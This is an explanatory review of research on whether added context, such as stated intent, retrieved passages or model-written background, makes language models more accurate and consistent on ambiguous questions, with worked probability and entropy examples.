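# Does Added Context Make Language Models More Reliable on Ambiguous Inputs?

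## Ambiguous inputs, added context and reliable answers

In research on language models, an *ambiguous input* is a request with two or more plausible *readings*, or specific interpretations, that call for different answers. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2024), in *Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?*, give the example "What is the home stadium of the Cardinals?" The answer is State Farm Stadium in Glendale, Arizona, if the question refers to the Arizona Cardinals football team, and Busch Stadium in St. Louis if it refers to the St. Louis Cardinals baseball team.

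A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It replies by continuing the text a person gives it, which is called the *prompt*. If the prompt contains only the Cardinals question, it doesn't specify which team is meant, but the model usually names a stadium anyway. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes how models often commit to one interpretation without mentioning others. A model's *default reading* is the interpretation it adopts when nothing in the prompt settles the matter, and its *prior answer* is the answer it gives from training alone.

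When a model names the wrong stadium, people tend to try again with more text, such as "I mean the baseball team", a line about where they live, or a pasted article. All of this is *added context*, which means any text in the prompt beyond the request itself.

A question with two possible readings is not necessarily ambiguous, because both readings can have the same answer. For example, the baseball and football Cardinals shared Busch Memorial Stadium in St. Louis from 1966 to 1987, so a question about the Cardinals' home stadium in 1975 has the same answer for either team.

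### Why an answer comes out wrong

Suppose a baseball fan asks the question and gets the wrong stadium. The model may have answered about the football team. It may have interpreted the question correctly but lacked the fact. Or it may have had all the information it needed, such as a note that the fan means the Missouri team and a list of stadiums by state, but combined it incorrectly. The fan cannot tell from the answer alone which error occurred, and each needs a different fix. A few words about the intended team fix a misreading but don't supply a missing fact, which requires a passage that states it. If the reasoning is at fault, no information is missing, though extra text might organize the material so that less reasoning is needed.

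Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested whether models misread ambiguous names even when they know both meanings. They took 49 names that belong both to a company and to something else, such as Apple, Jaguar and Boeing, and first checked that six models could describe both. Then they asked for a property that fits only one of them, such as a founding year or a date of birth. The models chose the right reading 80.0% of the time, and 90.5% when the prompt named the type of thing ("company Apple"). Lack of knowledge cannot explain the failures, since every name had passed the first check. On readings the models did not favour, where users would most need the hint, it raised the figure from 74.5% to only 85.1%. Mixtral, asked for the birth date of "a person Boeing", replied that Boeing is a corporation. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and with the hint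 the best of them, Llama 3, already reached 99%.

In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) examine how much of a model's apparent ignorance comes from unclear questions. They used a model to flag unclear questions in four well-known test sets, and it flagged between 16% and 53% of them. They then had models rewrite the flagged questions to be explicit. GPT-4o's score on one set, HotpotQA, rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. This gain is an upper bound because the rewriting model saw the correct answers. The flags are also imperfect, since the flagging model agreed with existing labels only about three times in four. Even with the clearer wording, many errors remained.

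Some of the remainder is missing knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts a model never stored from facts it stored but fails to recall. On the paper's benchmark, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts and were limited mainly by recall. Letting a model reason before answering recovered a substantial share of the failures. With recent models, a passage that states the fact may therefore often work as a reminder, and it probably helps most with obscure or very new facts.

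*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps distinguish bad reasoning from missing information by scoring separately whether a model has gathered enough information to determine the answer and whether it then answers correctly. Models given the same completed exchange of questions and replies still differed in whether they answered correctly. On the logic problems, however, models answered correctly once they had all the missing values, so failures there came from not asking for them. A correct answer also doesn't show that a model had enough information. In an earlier medical test, a mid-sized model answered 60–70% of cases correctly from incomplete information.

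### Kinds of ambiguity, and requests that are merely incomplete

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sort ambiguous questions into six types:

- **Time:** "Who was the president?" depends on the year.
- **Identity:** "Who is Ben Stone?" fits several unrelated characters.
- **Version:** "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.
- **Scope:** "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could want a continent, a front or a single battle.
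- **Word meaning:** "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" could want a literal translation or the name of a cultural symbol.
- **Place:** "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" depends on the country.

The Cardinals question is mainly a case of identity, but also of time, because the football team has moved more than once. Each type corresponds to the detail that would settle the question, so the list helps in deciding what context to add. In *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025) instead use three broad classes: syntactic ("I saw the man with a telescope"), semantic and contextual. They also show that earlier schemes put the same question under unrelated headings. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle's scheme includes unstated standards, which matter for advice, as when someone asks for the "best" smartwatches.

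Researchers disagree about which questions count as ambiguous. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous by this definition because Tbilisi and Atlanta conflict, while "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all true together. The definition excludes 206 questions in AmbigNQ, a standard dataset, that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous, and the First World War example looks doubtful too. The stricter definition seems better for judging reliability, because a model that answers "Rome" one day and "Italy" the next has changed its wording without contradicting itself.

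A request can also be incomplete rather than ambiguous. "Tickets cost 40 dollars each; how much do I owe?" has one reading, but it can't be answered without the number of tickets. In *An Empirical Study of the Role of Incompleteness and Ambiguity*, Naik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) call a question incomplete if an all-knowing oracle would return no answer and ambiguous if it would return more than one. *LHAW* (2026) makes much the same distinction for long tasks, using the terms "underspecification" and "semantic ambiguity". Many authors, though, call both underspecified. The distinction can also be unclear. "Who was the president?" looks ambiguous to someone thinking of a list of presidents and incomplete to someone thinking of the missing year.

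Whether a constraint is ambiguous or missing can still change what a model does. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, on tasks where some constraints are either worded ambiguously or left out. The agents' completion rate was 5.2 percentage points higher when the constraints were left out than when they were ambiguous, but every completed run with missing constraints failed the checks on those constraints.

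In either situation a model could ask for clarification, or it could practise *abstention* by declining to answer or saying that the information is insufficient. Su and Cardie found that models rarely do either. They tested ten models, the newest being GPT-4.1, and typically more than 95% of responses contained a direct answer. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of these models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous, so the figure overstates how well they can tell the two apart. Newer systems do not clearly behave differently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested agents that research a question at length, including GPT-5.4 with search tools, and their most common response to an underspecified query was to proceed without any sign of having noticed that details were missing.

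### What added context can contain

Added context can hold five different things. For someone who means the football team as it is today, they might look like this:

| What it contains | Term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The intended reading | Disambiguating context | "I mean the football team." |
| The answer | Sufficient context, if it leaves nothing open | "I mean the football team, which plays at State Farm Stadium." |
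| Background only | Answer-free context | "The football team joined the NFL in 1920." |
| A true fact about another person, time or place | Out-of-scope context | "The football team played at Sun Devil Stadium from 1988 to 2005." |
| A falsehood | False context | "The football team plays at Busch Stadium." |

*Sufficient context* has enough information for a definite answer. Containing the right answer somewhere is not enough, since an article that lists both teams' stadiums doesn't show which team the person meant. "I mean the football team" identifies the team but not its stadium, which is enough for a model that already knows where the football team plays. Real context also tends to mix these kinds of information. The background sentence in the table has no information about stadiums but happens to mention football, and a model may take that as a hint about which team the user meant, even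 if the user didn't intend one.

Much added context comes from software. In *retrieval*, a search system finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. When Su and Cardie gave their models Wikipedia passages this way, average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. They suggest that the gain on ambiguous questions was smaller because the models still lacked the user's intent, which an encyclopedia cannot supply. The passages also made clarifying questions even rarer.

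A model can also write its own context. Keluskar and colleagues had GPT-4o expand each question with relevant information before answering it. Similarity between its answers and the reference answers rose from 0.759 to 0.789, on a scale where 1 means identical. With questions that people had disambiguated by hand, it reached 0.858. Keluskar and colleagues attribute part of the gap to cases in which the model added the wrong context and then answered accordingly.

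### Correct and consistent

Reliability has two parts. The answer should be correct, and the model should give it again when someone repeats or rewords the question.

Repetition matters because most models answer partly by chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one, a procedure called *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the software draws less likely options. At temperature *T*, the software in effect raises each probability that the model assigns at temperature 1 to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if a model gives the football stadium 60% and the baseball stadium 40% at temperature 1, and each name is a single step, the split at temperature 0.2 is 88% to 12%. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely option, here the football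 stadium.

This makes the model more consistent but lowers the baseball fan's chance of getting a right answer from 40% to 12%. Over many questions, gains where the default reading is right should offset losses where it is wrong, which may be why Keluskar and colleagues found little difference in correctness between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0.

Researchers measure consistency in conflicting ways. *BrainBench* (2026) defines accuracy as the share of all runs that are correct, and consistency as the share of questions answered correctly in all ten runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, and then averages the scores. A task scores 1 if the system always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and 0 if the system gets it right half the time.

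Two hypothetical models show how much these measures can differ. The first answers every question correctly in eight runs out of ten. The second is right in all ten runs on 80 questions out of 100 and wrong in all ten on the other 20. Both have an accuracy of 80%. By the *BrainBench* measure, the first has a consistency of 0% and the second 80%. By the Rabanser formula, the first scores 0.36 and the second 1. The second model's 20 failures are *self-consistent errors*, wrong answers that have the same meaning in every run. Such errors are fairly common in practice. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under five styles of prompt on 77 of 200 medical questions.

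Turning off random sampling does not guarantee consistent answers either. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) turned it off for 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, and reworded questions without changing their meaning. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five points, but up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong answers. Adding context also changes a prompt's wording, so a different answer is weak evidence that the content of the context caused the change.

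Context can push the two parts of reliability in opposite directions. Suppose a model names each stadium half the time, and a retrieved article about Arizona makes it name State Farm Stadium every time. Its answers no longer vary, so their entropy falls. The chance of a correct answer rises from 50% to 100% for the football fan and falls from 50% to 0% for the baseball fan. This change in the chance of a correct answer, for one input with one intended reading, is the *item-level effect* of the context. The effect averages to zero over equal numbers of football and baseball fans.

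All these figures depend on judgments about which answers are correct, and researchers often leave those judgments to another model, called a *model judge*. Su and Cardie, for example, had GPT-5-nano label each response as an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Model judges also make mistakes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues checked models in a similar role, answering yes-or-no questions in a guessing game. The models gave the same answer all three times on 92–96% of the questions and matched a human annotator on 91–96%, with most disagreements over borderline members of a category. In their medical tasks, where a model had to match questions to items in a clinical guideline, 7% of the replies they audited were clear mismatches, including one that treated a question about the type of hair loss as a question about its duration.

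When a question is ambiguous, the reference answer may cover only one reading, and a more careful judge would not solve that problem. For example, the question in the title of the paper by Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle is about the richest club in "the championship", and its reference answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o's answer, Leicester City, counted as an error, but the Championship is the name of English football's second division, where Leicester City have played.

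## How context narrows the possible answers

The stadium a model names for the Cardinals depends on which team it takes the question to be about, and on what it would answer about that team. Probability theory separates the two. Let *q* be the question, *r* a reading and *a* an answer. Then

*p*(*a* | *q*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *q*) *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means a sum over all readings. The first factor, *p*(*r* | *q*), is the chance that the model adopts a particular reading. The second, *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*), is the chance that it gives a particular answer once it has adopted that reading. Statisticians call a distribution of this form a *mixture*.

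Suppose a model takes the question to be about football half the time and about baseball half the time. For football, it always names State Farm Stadium. For baseball, it names Busch Stadium 80% of the time and a wrong stadium the other 20%. A baseball fan therefore has a 40% chance of a correct answer. Adding "I mean the baseball team" raises that to 80%. Adding a note on where the baseball team plays instead raises it only to 50%, if the model still takes the question to be about football half the time. The fan needs both additions to be sure of a correct answer.

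Each kind of added context acts on these factors differently:

| Added context | Effect on the choice of reading | Effect on the answer within a reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disambiguating | Favours the intended reading | None, if it only names the reading |
| Sufficient | Settles the reading, if it was open | Favours the correct answer |
| Answer-free | None, unless the background hints at a reading | Small, though it may help the model recall a fact |
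| Out-of-scope | May favour the wrong person, time or place | May favour an answer that is true of something else |
| False | Depends on the falsehood | Favours a wrong answer |

Which readings matter also depends on the model. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the 2016 film will name Johansson every time, with no sign of uncertainty, even though the question is still ambiguous. The paper therefore distinguishes *world ambiguity*, which covers all the valid answers, from *model ambiguity*, which covers only those a given model can produce. Telling this model that the user means the 1967 film would clarify the question but would not give the model the name it lacks.

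### Uncertainty about the reading and about the fact

*Entropy* measures how widely a model's answers are spread. In bits, it is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each answer and the sum runs over all possible answers. Entropy is 0 bits when one answer is certain, 1 bit when two are equally likely and 2 bits when four are. Researchers usually measure *semantic entropy*, which counts answers with the same meaning, such as "Busch Stadium" and "They play at Busch Stadium", as one.

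The entropy of a mixture splits into two parts:

*H*(*A* | *q*) = *I*(*A*; *R* | *q*) + Σ *p*(*r* | *q*) *H*(*A* | *q*, *r*)

Here *A* and *R* stand for the answer and the reading before either is known. The first part, the *mutual information*, is how much learning the reading would lower the answer's entropy, on average. The second is the average entropy that remains once the reading is fixed. In the stadium example, the total is 1.36 bits, of which 1.00 comes from not knowing the team and 0.36 from uncertainty about where the baseball team plays. Many papers call the first part *aleatoric* uncertainty, meaning that it lies in the question, and the second *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge.

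The first part includes uncertainty about the reading only where it affects the answer. If the question is about 1975, the answer is Busch Memorial Stadium for both teams, so the first part is zero even for a model that has no idea which team the user means. The entropy of the readings would still be 1 bit. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two quantities are equal when every reading has one definite answer and no two readings share it. The paper also explains why a shared answer can still cause a problem later. "What is the tallest building in the world?" may have the same answer whether the user means height to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but the answer to a follow-up question might depend on which they meant.

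The second part is not always a sign of ignorance either, because some clear questions have several correct answers. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) give the example of a request to name one essential component of the fire triangle, where heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. A model that divides its answers evenly among them has high entropy but is never wrong. Tomov and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy ranked questions by the model's true error, using versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.73–0.91 on questions with one correct answer but only 0.52–0.67 on two sets of questions with several.

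*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) treats sampling as a third source of uncertainty, alongside ambiguity and gaps in knowledge. If a model names one of the two stadiums 60% of the time and the other 40% at temperature 1, the entropy is 0.97 bits. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduces the entropy to about 0.52 bits, although the model has received no new information about the user or the teams.

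### When a helpful cue raises uncertainty

On average, context lowers entropy or leaves it unchanged, though a particular context can raise it. The average is over all possible contexts, weighted by their probability.

In a simple example, a question has two readings, A and B, with different answers, and the model can answer both correctly. Of every 100 users, 90 mean A and 10 mean B. The model assigns the readings these same probabilities, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. The model then receives a cue, such as a remark about the user's interests, that points to the intended reading 90% of the time.

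Among the 90 users who mean A, the cue points to A for 81 and to B for 9. Among the 10 who mean B, it points to B for 9 and to A for 1. So 18 users have a cue for B, and half of them mean B. For these users, the model should assign 50% to each meaning, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The other 82 have a cue for A, and 81 of them mean A, so the model should assign about 98.8% to A, which gives an entropy of about 0.10 bits. The average entropy over all 100 users is about 0.26 bits, well below the 0.47 bits without the cue.

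For the ten users who meant B, though, entropy rises and falls with accuracy. Nine of them have a cue that points to B. It raises their chance of a correct answer from 10% to 50% but makes the model less certain, because the evidence now conflicts with the default reading. The tenth has a misleading cue, which makes the model more certain and lowers this user's chance of a correct answer from 10% to 1.2%. Low entropy is therefore not proof that an answer is correct, since the model is most certain for the user it is most likely to answer incorrectly.

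How much the cue helps overall also depends on how the software chooses answers. If it samples at temperature 1, the cue raises the share of users who get a correct answer from 82% to 89%. If it always picks the likelier answer, the share is 90% with or without the cue. Without the cue, the model always answers A, which is right for 90 of every 100 users. With the cue, it is right for the 81 who meant A and have a cue for A. The 18 users with a cue for B are equally likely to mean A or B, so the model is right for 9 of them if it breaks the tie at random. A cue would have to be more reliable than this one to make B the likelier answer.

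Models can also have low entropy on ambiguous questions without an unlucky cue. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B tends to pick one reading of an underspecified question arbitrarily, and that its measured uncertainty is then lower than on questions it answers incorrectly.

### Estimating uncertainty about the reading

Entropy alone cannot show where uncertainty comes from. A 50/50 split between two stadiums could come from ambiguity about which team the user means or, if the team is clear, from uncertainty about which stadium is correct. Tomov and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any score computed only from the probabilities of the answers. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) nevertheless infers the source from the spread of answers, without changing the question. That may work if the wording of each answer shows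 which reading it assumes, as when one mentions football and another baseball. Most methods instead generate possible readings of the question.

*Input clarification ensembling*, which Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, estimates both parts of the entropy formula:

1. A model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "'This country' refers to the US" for "Who is the president of this country?"
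2. The software adds each clarification to the question in turn, and a model answers each version ten times.
3. A model groups answers that have the same meaning.
4. The entropy of all the answers pooled together is the total uncertainty. The average entropy within each version is the part that remains once the reading is fixed. The difference between them is the part due to the reading.

Hou and colleagues tested whether this last figure could separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a random ambiguous question ranks above a random clear one, for which guessing gives 50%. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, with GPT-3.5 answering and GPT-4 writing the clarifications, the method scored 71.7% and plain semantic entropy scored 54.9%. On a set of deliberately vague instructions, the scores were 81.3% and 66.0%.

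The method is weakest at its first step, generating clarifications. When Hou and colleagues used the clarifications supplied with AmbigQA instead of GPT-4's, the score rose from 71.7% to 89.8%. Some of the ambiguities in that dataset become apparent only after reading Wikipedia pages, and the estimate leaves out any reading the model doesn't generate. If a clarification is vague, the method also counts the remaining ambiguity as missing knowledge. Finally, the method relies on the model's answer frequencies being *calibrated*, meaning that answers it gives 80% of the time are right about 80% of the time.

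INTENT-SIM, from *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025), estimates the entropy over a question's possible interpretations without answering the question. A model writes one clarifying question, then generates ten replies to it in the role of the user. A second model groups replies with the same meaning, and the entropy across the groups is the score. In one example, the original question was how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and the clarifying question was whether the user meant awards won or nominations. The simulated replies were 80% awards won and 20% nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

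Zhang and Choi studied when a clarifying question is worth the user's time. This is a harder test than detecting ambiguity, because the model's first answer must be wrong and the model must be able to improve on it when given the intended reading. Many errors remain even after clarification. When the intended readings were ones that users would often have in mind, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy on AmbigQA from 51.8% to 61.8%, so more than a third of its answers were still wrong. When every listed reading counted equally, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 40.8%. The mixture formula predicts this larger gain, because a default answer is most likely to miss rare readings.

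INTENT-SIM had the best AUROC in four of six combinations of model and task, but its scores were only 50% to 63%. With GPT-3 on AmbigQA, clarifying the 30% of questions it ranked highest captured 49% of the gain from clarifying all of them, the same share as with semantic entropy. The models, GPT-3 and Llama 2, are old, but even with newer models, a single clarifying question can miss other ambiguities. If the question is about which team the user means, the simulated replies may never show that the year is also unclear.

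### Newer methods

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) keep Hou and colleagues' clarifications but drop the rule that two answers either mean the same or don't. "Somewhat high" is closer to "extremely high" than to "low", and strict grouping ignores this difference in closeness. Their method gives each pair of answers a similarity score, arranges the scores in a matrix, scales the matrix's eigenvalues to add up to one and computes their entropy. For two answers, a similarity of 1 gives 0 bits and a similarity of 0 gives 1 bit, as with strict grouping, while a similarity of 0.8 gives 0.47 bits. Walha and colleagues prove that the split into two parts still holds for this kind of entropy.

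Nahum and colleagues argue for measuring ambiguity from clarifications alone, without generating answers. A model that doesn't know the facts may give the same guess under every reading, which hides the ambiguity, or answer two wordings of the same reading differently, which suggests ambiguity that isn't there. Their method generates clarifications, groups those with the same meaning, estimates how likely each group is and computes the entropy across the groups. They compared it with the two answer-based methods on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.2 90B, using the same clarifications for all three methods. It had an average AUROC of 63.3%, against 60.9% for the better of the other two, with between a twenty-sixth and a quarter as much output text. Most of the gain came from requests for database queries, where one reading can have many valid answers. The difference on AmbigQA was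 negligible.

The retest also shows little improvement in detection. Clarification ensembling scored 72.0% on AmbigQA with Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost the same as the 71.7% Hou and colleagues reported with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the two test set-ups differed. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) suggests this may be because a model settles on one reading as it writes clarifications, which removes the ambiguity before it is measured.

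Tang and colleagues' method, CircleClar, looks for model ambiguity instead. It has a model list every plausible answer to a question and write, for each one, a clarified question that should lead to it. The model then answers each clarified question several times, and CircleClar keeps only the answers that come back reliably. The model should abstain if no answers remain, answer if one does, and ask what the user means if several do. In seven of twelve tests on Qwen3 models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, CircleClar was the best of four methods at finding the answers a model could produce. Asking the larger models once for all plausible answers also worked well. Most of the earlier methods compared, including clarification ensembling and INTENT-SIM, did little better than chance at detecting whether a model could answer more than one reading. CircleClar also keeps a false answer if the model repeats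 it every time.

### Models that do not update properly

The 90/10 example assumes a model that changes its probabilities exactly as much as the evidence warrants. This requires accurate estimates of how often users mean each reading and how reliable the cue is. Suppose the cue is worthless and points to A or B at random, but the model still treats it as 90% reliable. Average entropy then rises from 0.47 to about 0.55 bits, and accuracy with sampling falls from 82% to 70%. Context is no longer guaranteed to lower entropy on average, because the cue points to each reading at a different rate than the model's estimates imply.

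Language models are trained to predict text, and nothing in their design ensures that adding a passage changes their answers in a way that is consistent with the answers they give without it. *Susceptibility scores* measure how easily context sways a model's answers about a particular person, place or thing, but not whether the changes are justified.

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, measured uncertainty in two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, before and after adding passages to factual questions. An irrelevant passage should change nothing. On one set of questions, however, it lowered Llama 2's average semantic entropy from 4.86 to 4.37 and Mistral's from 5.66 to 3.73. A relevant passage lowered them further, to 3.19 and 3.26. (The scale differs from the bits used above.)

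Soudani and colleagues also propose that a model's uncertainty should rise when it switches from a correct answer to an incorrect one after seeing a passage. With passages from a standard search method, Llama 2's uncertainty instead fell in such cases, from 4.15 to 3.55. This is weaker evidence of faulty updating, since even a model that updated perfectly would become more certain of a wrong answer after a passage that happened to point to it. The same reasoning can't explain why irrelevant passages lowered Llama 2's entropy overall. That fall must have come from questions on which the passage changed the answer, because when Llama 2 kept its original answer, its entropy rose slightly on average, from 3.90 to 4.32.

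## Context that identifies the meaning of a factual question

The mixture formula predicts when stating the intended reading will help. To test its predictions, researchers need questions that come with a list of possible readings and an answer for each. Much of the evidence comes from AmbigQA, a collection of such questions.

### AmbigQA

AmbigQA has 14,042 questions that people typed into Google's search engine. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, paid workers to search English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When the workers found more than one, they wrote a separate version of the question for each answer, changing as few words as possible. For example, "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" became one question about Clay Matthews Jr., who had 69.5, and one about Clay Matthews III, who had 91.5. (Strictly, AmbigQA is the name of the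 task and AmbigNQ the name of the dataset, but many later papers call both AmbigQA.)

More than half of the questions in the development and test parts had several answers. The share was 47% in the training part, where only one worker looked for answers to each question and probably missed some. In a sample of 100 questions, only 23% involved an unclear reference to a person or thing, such as "the Cardinals", while 39% involved an unclear reference to an event. For example, one question asks when a couple in *Grey's Anatomy* get married, which they do informally in season 5 and legally in season 7.

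People are often unaware of these ambiguities when they ask a question. Someone who wants to know when *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out may not know that it premiered in London 12 days before its release in cinemas. An early system that rewrote questions without reading Wikipedia had similar trouble. Its rewrites looked reasonable but didn't match the facts. For example, one was about where *Snow White and the Huntsman*, a 2012 film, was filmed in 2017.

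How Min and colleagues built the dataset affects what later results mean. Workers wrote each rewrite after finding its answer, so a rewrite can include a detail that an ordinary user wouldn't think to give, such as the name of the cinema that hosted the premiere. Results with human rewrites are therefore probably close to the best that naming a reading can achieve. The dataset also doesn't record which answer the original searcher wanted, and a score averaged over all the rewrites gives a rare reading as much weight as a common one. The answers stop at the end of 2017, so a model that gives the date of this year's new *Family Guy* season can lose marks even though its answer is current.

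Tang and colleagues require a clarification to have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film *The Jungle Book*?" has one answer, but it isn't a valid clarification of a question about who voiced the snake.

### Passages supply facts but not intent

In May 2026, Su and Cardie published a comparison of ten models' answers with and without Wikipedia passages. They used 1,000 AmbigQA questions (425 clear and 575 ambiguous) and 2,460 human rewrites of the ambiguous ones. The passages also came from AmbigQA. The table shows the models' average accuracy and the range of changes for individual models, in percentage points.

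| Questions | Without passages | With passages | Smallest and largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | 54% | 67% | 0.0 to +30.6 |
| Ambiguous | 46% | 55% | +1.6 to +20.5 |
| Human rewrites | 43% | 47% | −3.1 to +14.8 |

Passages helped the weaker models most. Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest of the ten, rose from 25.2% to 45.7% on ambiguous questions, while GPT-4 rose only from 55.1% to 56.7%. One would expect this if passages mainly supply facts, since the stronger models can already produce more of those facts without a passage.

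In Su and Cardie's results, passages produced an average gain of 8.4 points on ambiguous questions and 13.2 on unambiguous ones, and eight of the ten models gained more on the unambiguous ones. At one point Su and Cardie write that ambiguous questions gain more, but this is probably a slip, because the same sentence explains that missing intent holds the ambiguous questions back, which fits the averages.

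For example, a passage that gives the sack totals of both Clay Matthews Jr. and his son doesn't show which man the user means. The search system can't determine this either, because it works from the same ambiguous question.

The human rewrites are the clearest questions but have the lowest accuracy, probably because they ask about every reading, including obscure ones, while a model can answer an ambiguous question with the best-known answer. Questions with many readings also contribute more rewrites to the average. Without passages, the best model answered every rewrite correctly for 21.6% of the ambiguous questions, and the weakest for 3.3%. Tang and colleagues found the same limit in newer models, where larger models could produce more of an AmbigQA question's valid answers but even the strongest fell well short of the full list.

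The low score for rewrites therefore doesn't mean that clarification does harm. A test of its effect has to fix one intended reading and score the same question with and without the clarification. Zhang and Choi ran such a test on GPT-3 and found that clarification raised its accuracy considerably.

Three models did slightly worse on the rewritten questions with passages than without: GPT-3.5 Turbo by 3.1 points, GPT-4 by 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.3. This is possibly because the dataset's passages belong to the original question, so they may focus on a different reading from the rewritten one.

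An appendix to the paper repeats the comparison with a setting that tells models to refuse ambiguous questions, judging by its name. The appendix lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, while the main results list the 3.5 versions. The pattern is almost the same, and average accuracy rises from 44% to 54% on ambiguous questions and from 52% to 66% on unambiguous ones.

### Passages make clarifying questions rarer

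The responses Su and Cardie collected from models rarely included clarifying questions, and providing passages made them even rarer. On average, 1.2% of responses to ambiguous questions included one without passages, and 0.4% did with them. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate, which fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, or from about 13 questions to two. The drop for any single model is uncertain because these numbers are so small, but no model's rate on ambiguous questions rose with passages.

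Passages also changed the models' judgments when Su and Cardie asked them directly whether a question was ambiguous. Without passages, GPT-4o correctly identified 80.3% of the ambiguous questions but only 38.1% of the clear ones. With passages, it identified 62.4% of the ambiguous questions and 64.2% of the clear ones. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the presence of passages as a sign that the question is answerable, without checking whether the passages support several readings. This doesn't explain every model's results, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, became more likely to call both kinds of question ambiguous with passages.

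If this explanation is right, retrieval gives the model more facts but makes it less likely to ask which fact the user wants, a drawback that accuracy scores don't show. Passages can similarly make a model less likely to abstain.

The rates are low partly because Su and Cardie's models could simply answer. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) made models choose between answering and asking for clarification on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions labeled for ambiguity. GPT-4o asked for clarification on 15.4% of the ambiguous questions and 4.4% of the clear ones. A model trained to ask when necessary did so on 49.5% of the ambiguous questions, but its overall accuracy of 60.0% implies that it also asked on roughly 30% of the clear ones.

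### Context that a model writes itself

In November 2024, Keluskar and colleagues tested context that a model writes itself, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA's training set. They also tested a simpler method, in which the model only reworded the question to begin with "what" and specify the kind of thing or period it asked about. The scores again measure similarity to the reference answers.

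| Form of the question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.759 | 0.692 |
| Reworded with "what" | 0.778 | 0.707 |
| With context the model wrote | 0.789 | 0.710 |
| Human rewrite | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Context written by the model itself closed about 30% of the gap between the original question and the human rewrite for GPT-4o, and about 20% for GPT-4o mini. Rewording the question alone achieved most of this improvement. Rewording lengthened the average question from 9 words to 13, while adding context lengthened it to 127.

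The human rewrites did better because their writers knew which reading the reference answer required. A model that writes its own context has no information about the user beyond the question, so it has to guess. Suppose that of every 100 people who ask where the Cardinals play, 60 mean the football team and 40 mean the baseball team. A model that can name both stadiums, and picks football 60% of the time and baseball 40%, answers 52% of people correctly, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it first writes a paragraph about one of the teams, chosen with the same probabilities, and then answers about that team, it is still right 52% of the time. Some people who meant the baseball team now get the right stadium, but others who would have got it no longer do.

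Writing context can still help in this example if it makes the model choose football every time, which raises the figure to 60%. It can also help the model recall a fact. But it can't raise the figure to 100%, as a statement from each user could.

Keluskar and colleagues' results show signs of this trade-off. Across the full sample, incorrect additions held the average down, a problem they did not see with simple rewording. But the added context moved answers closer to the reference answer on a subset of questions where the annotators' answer to the rewritten question matched it exactly.

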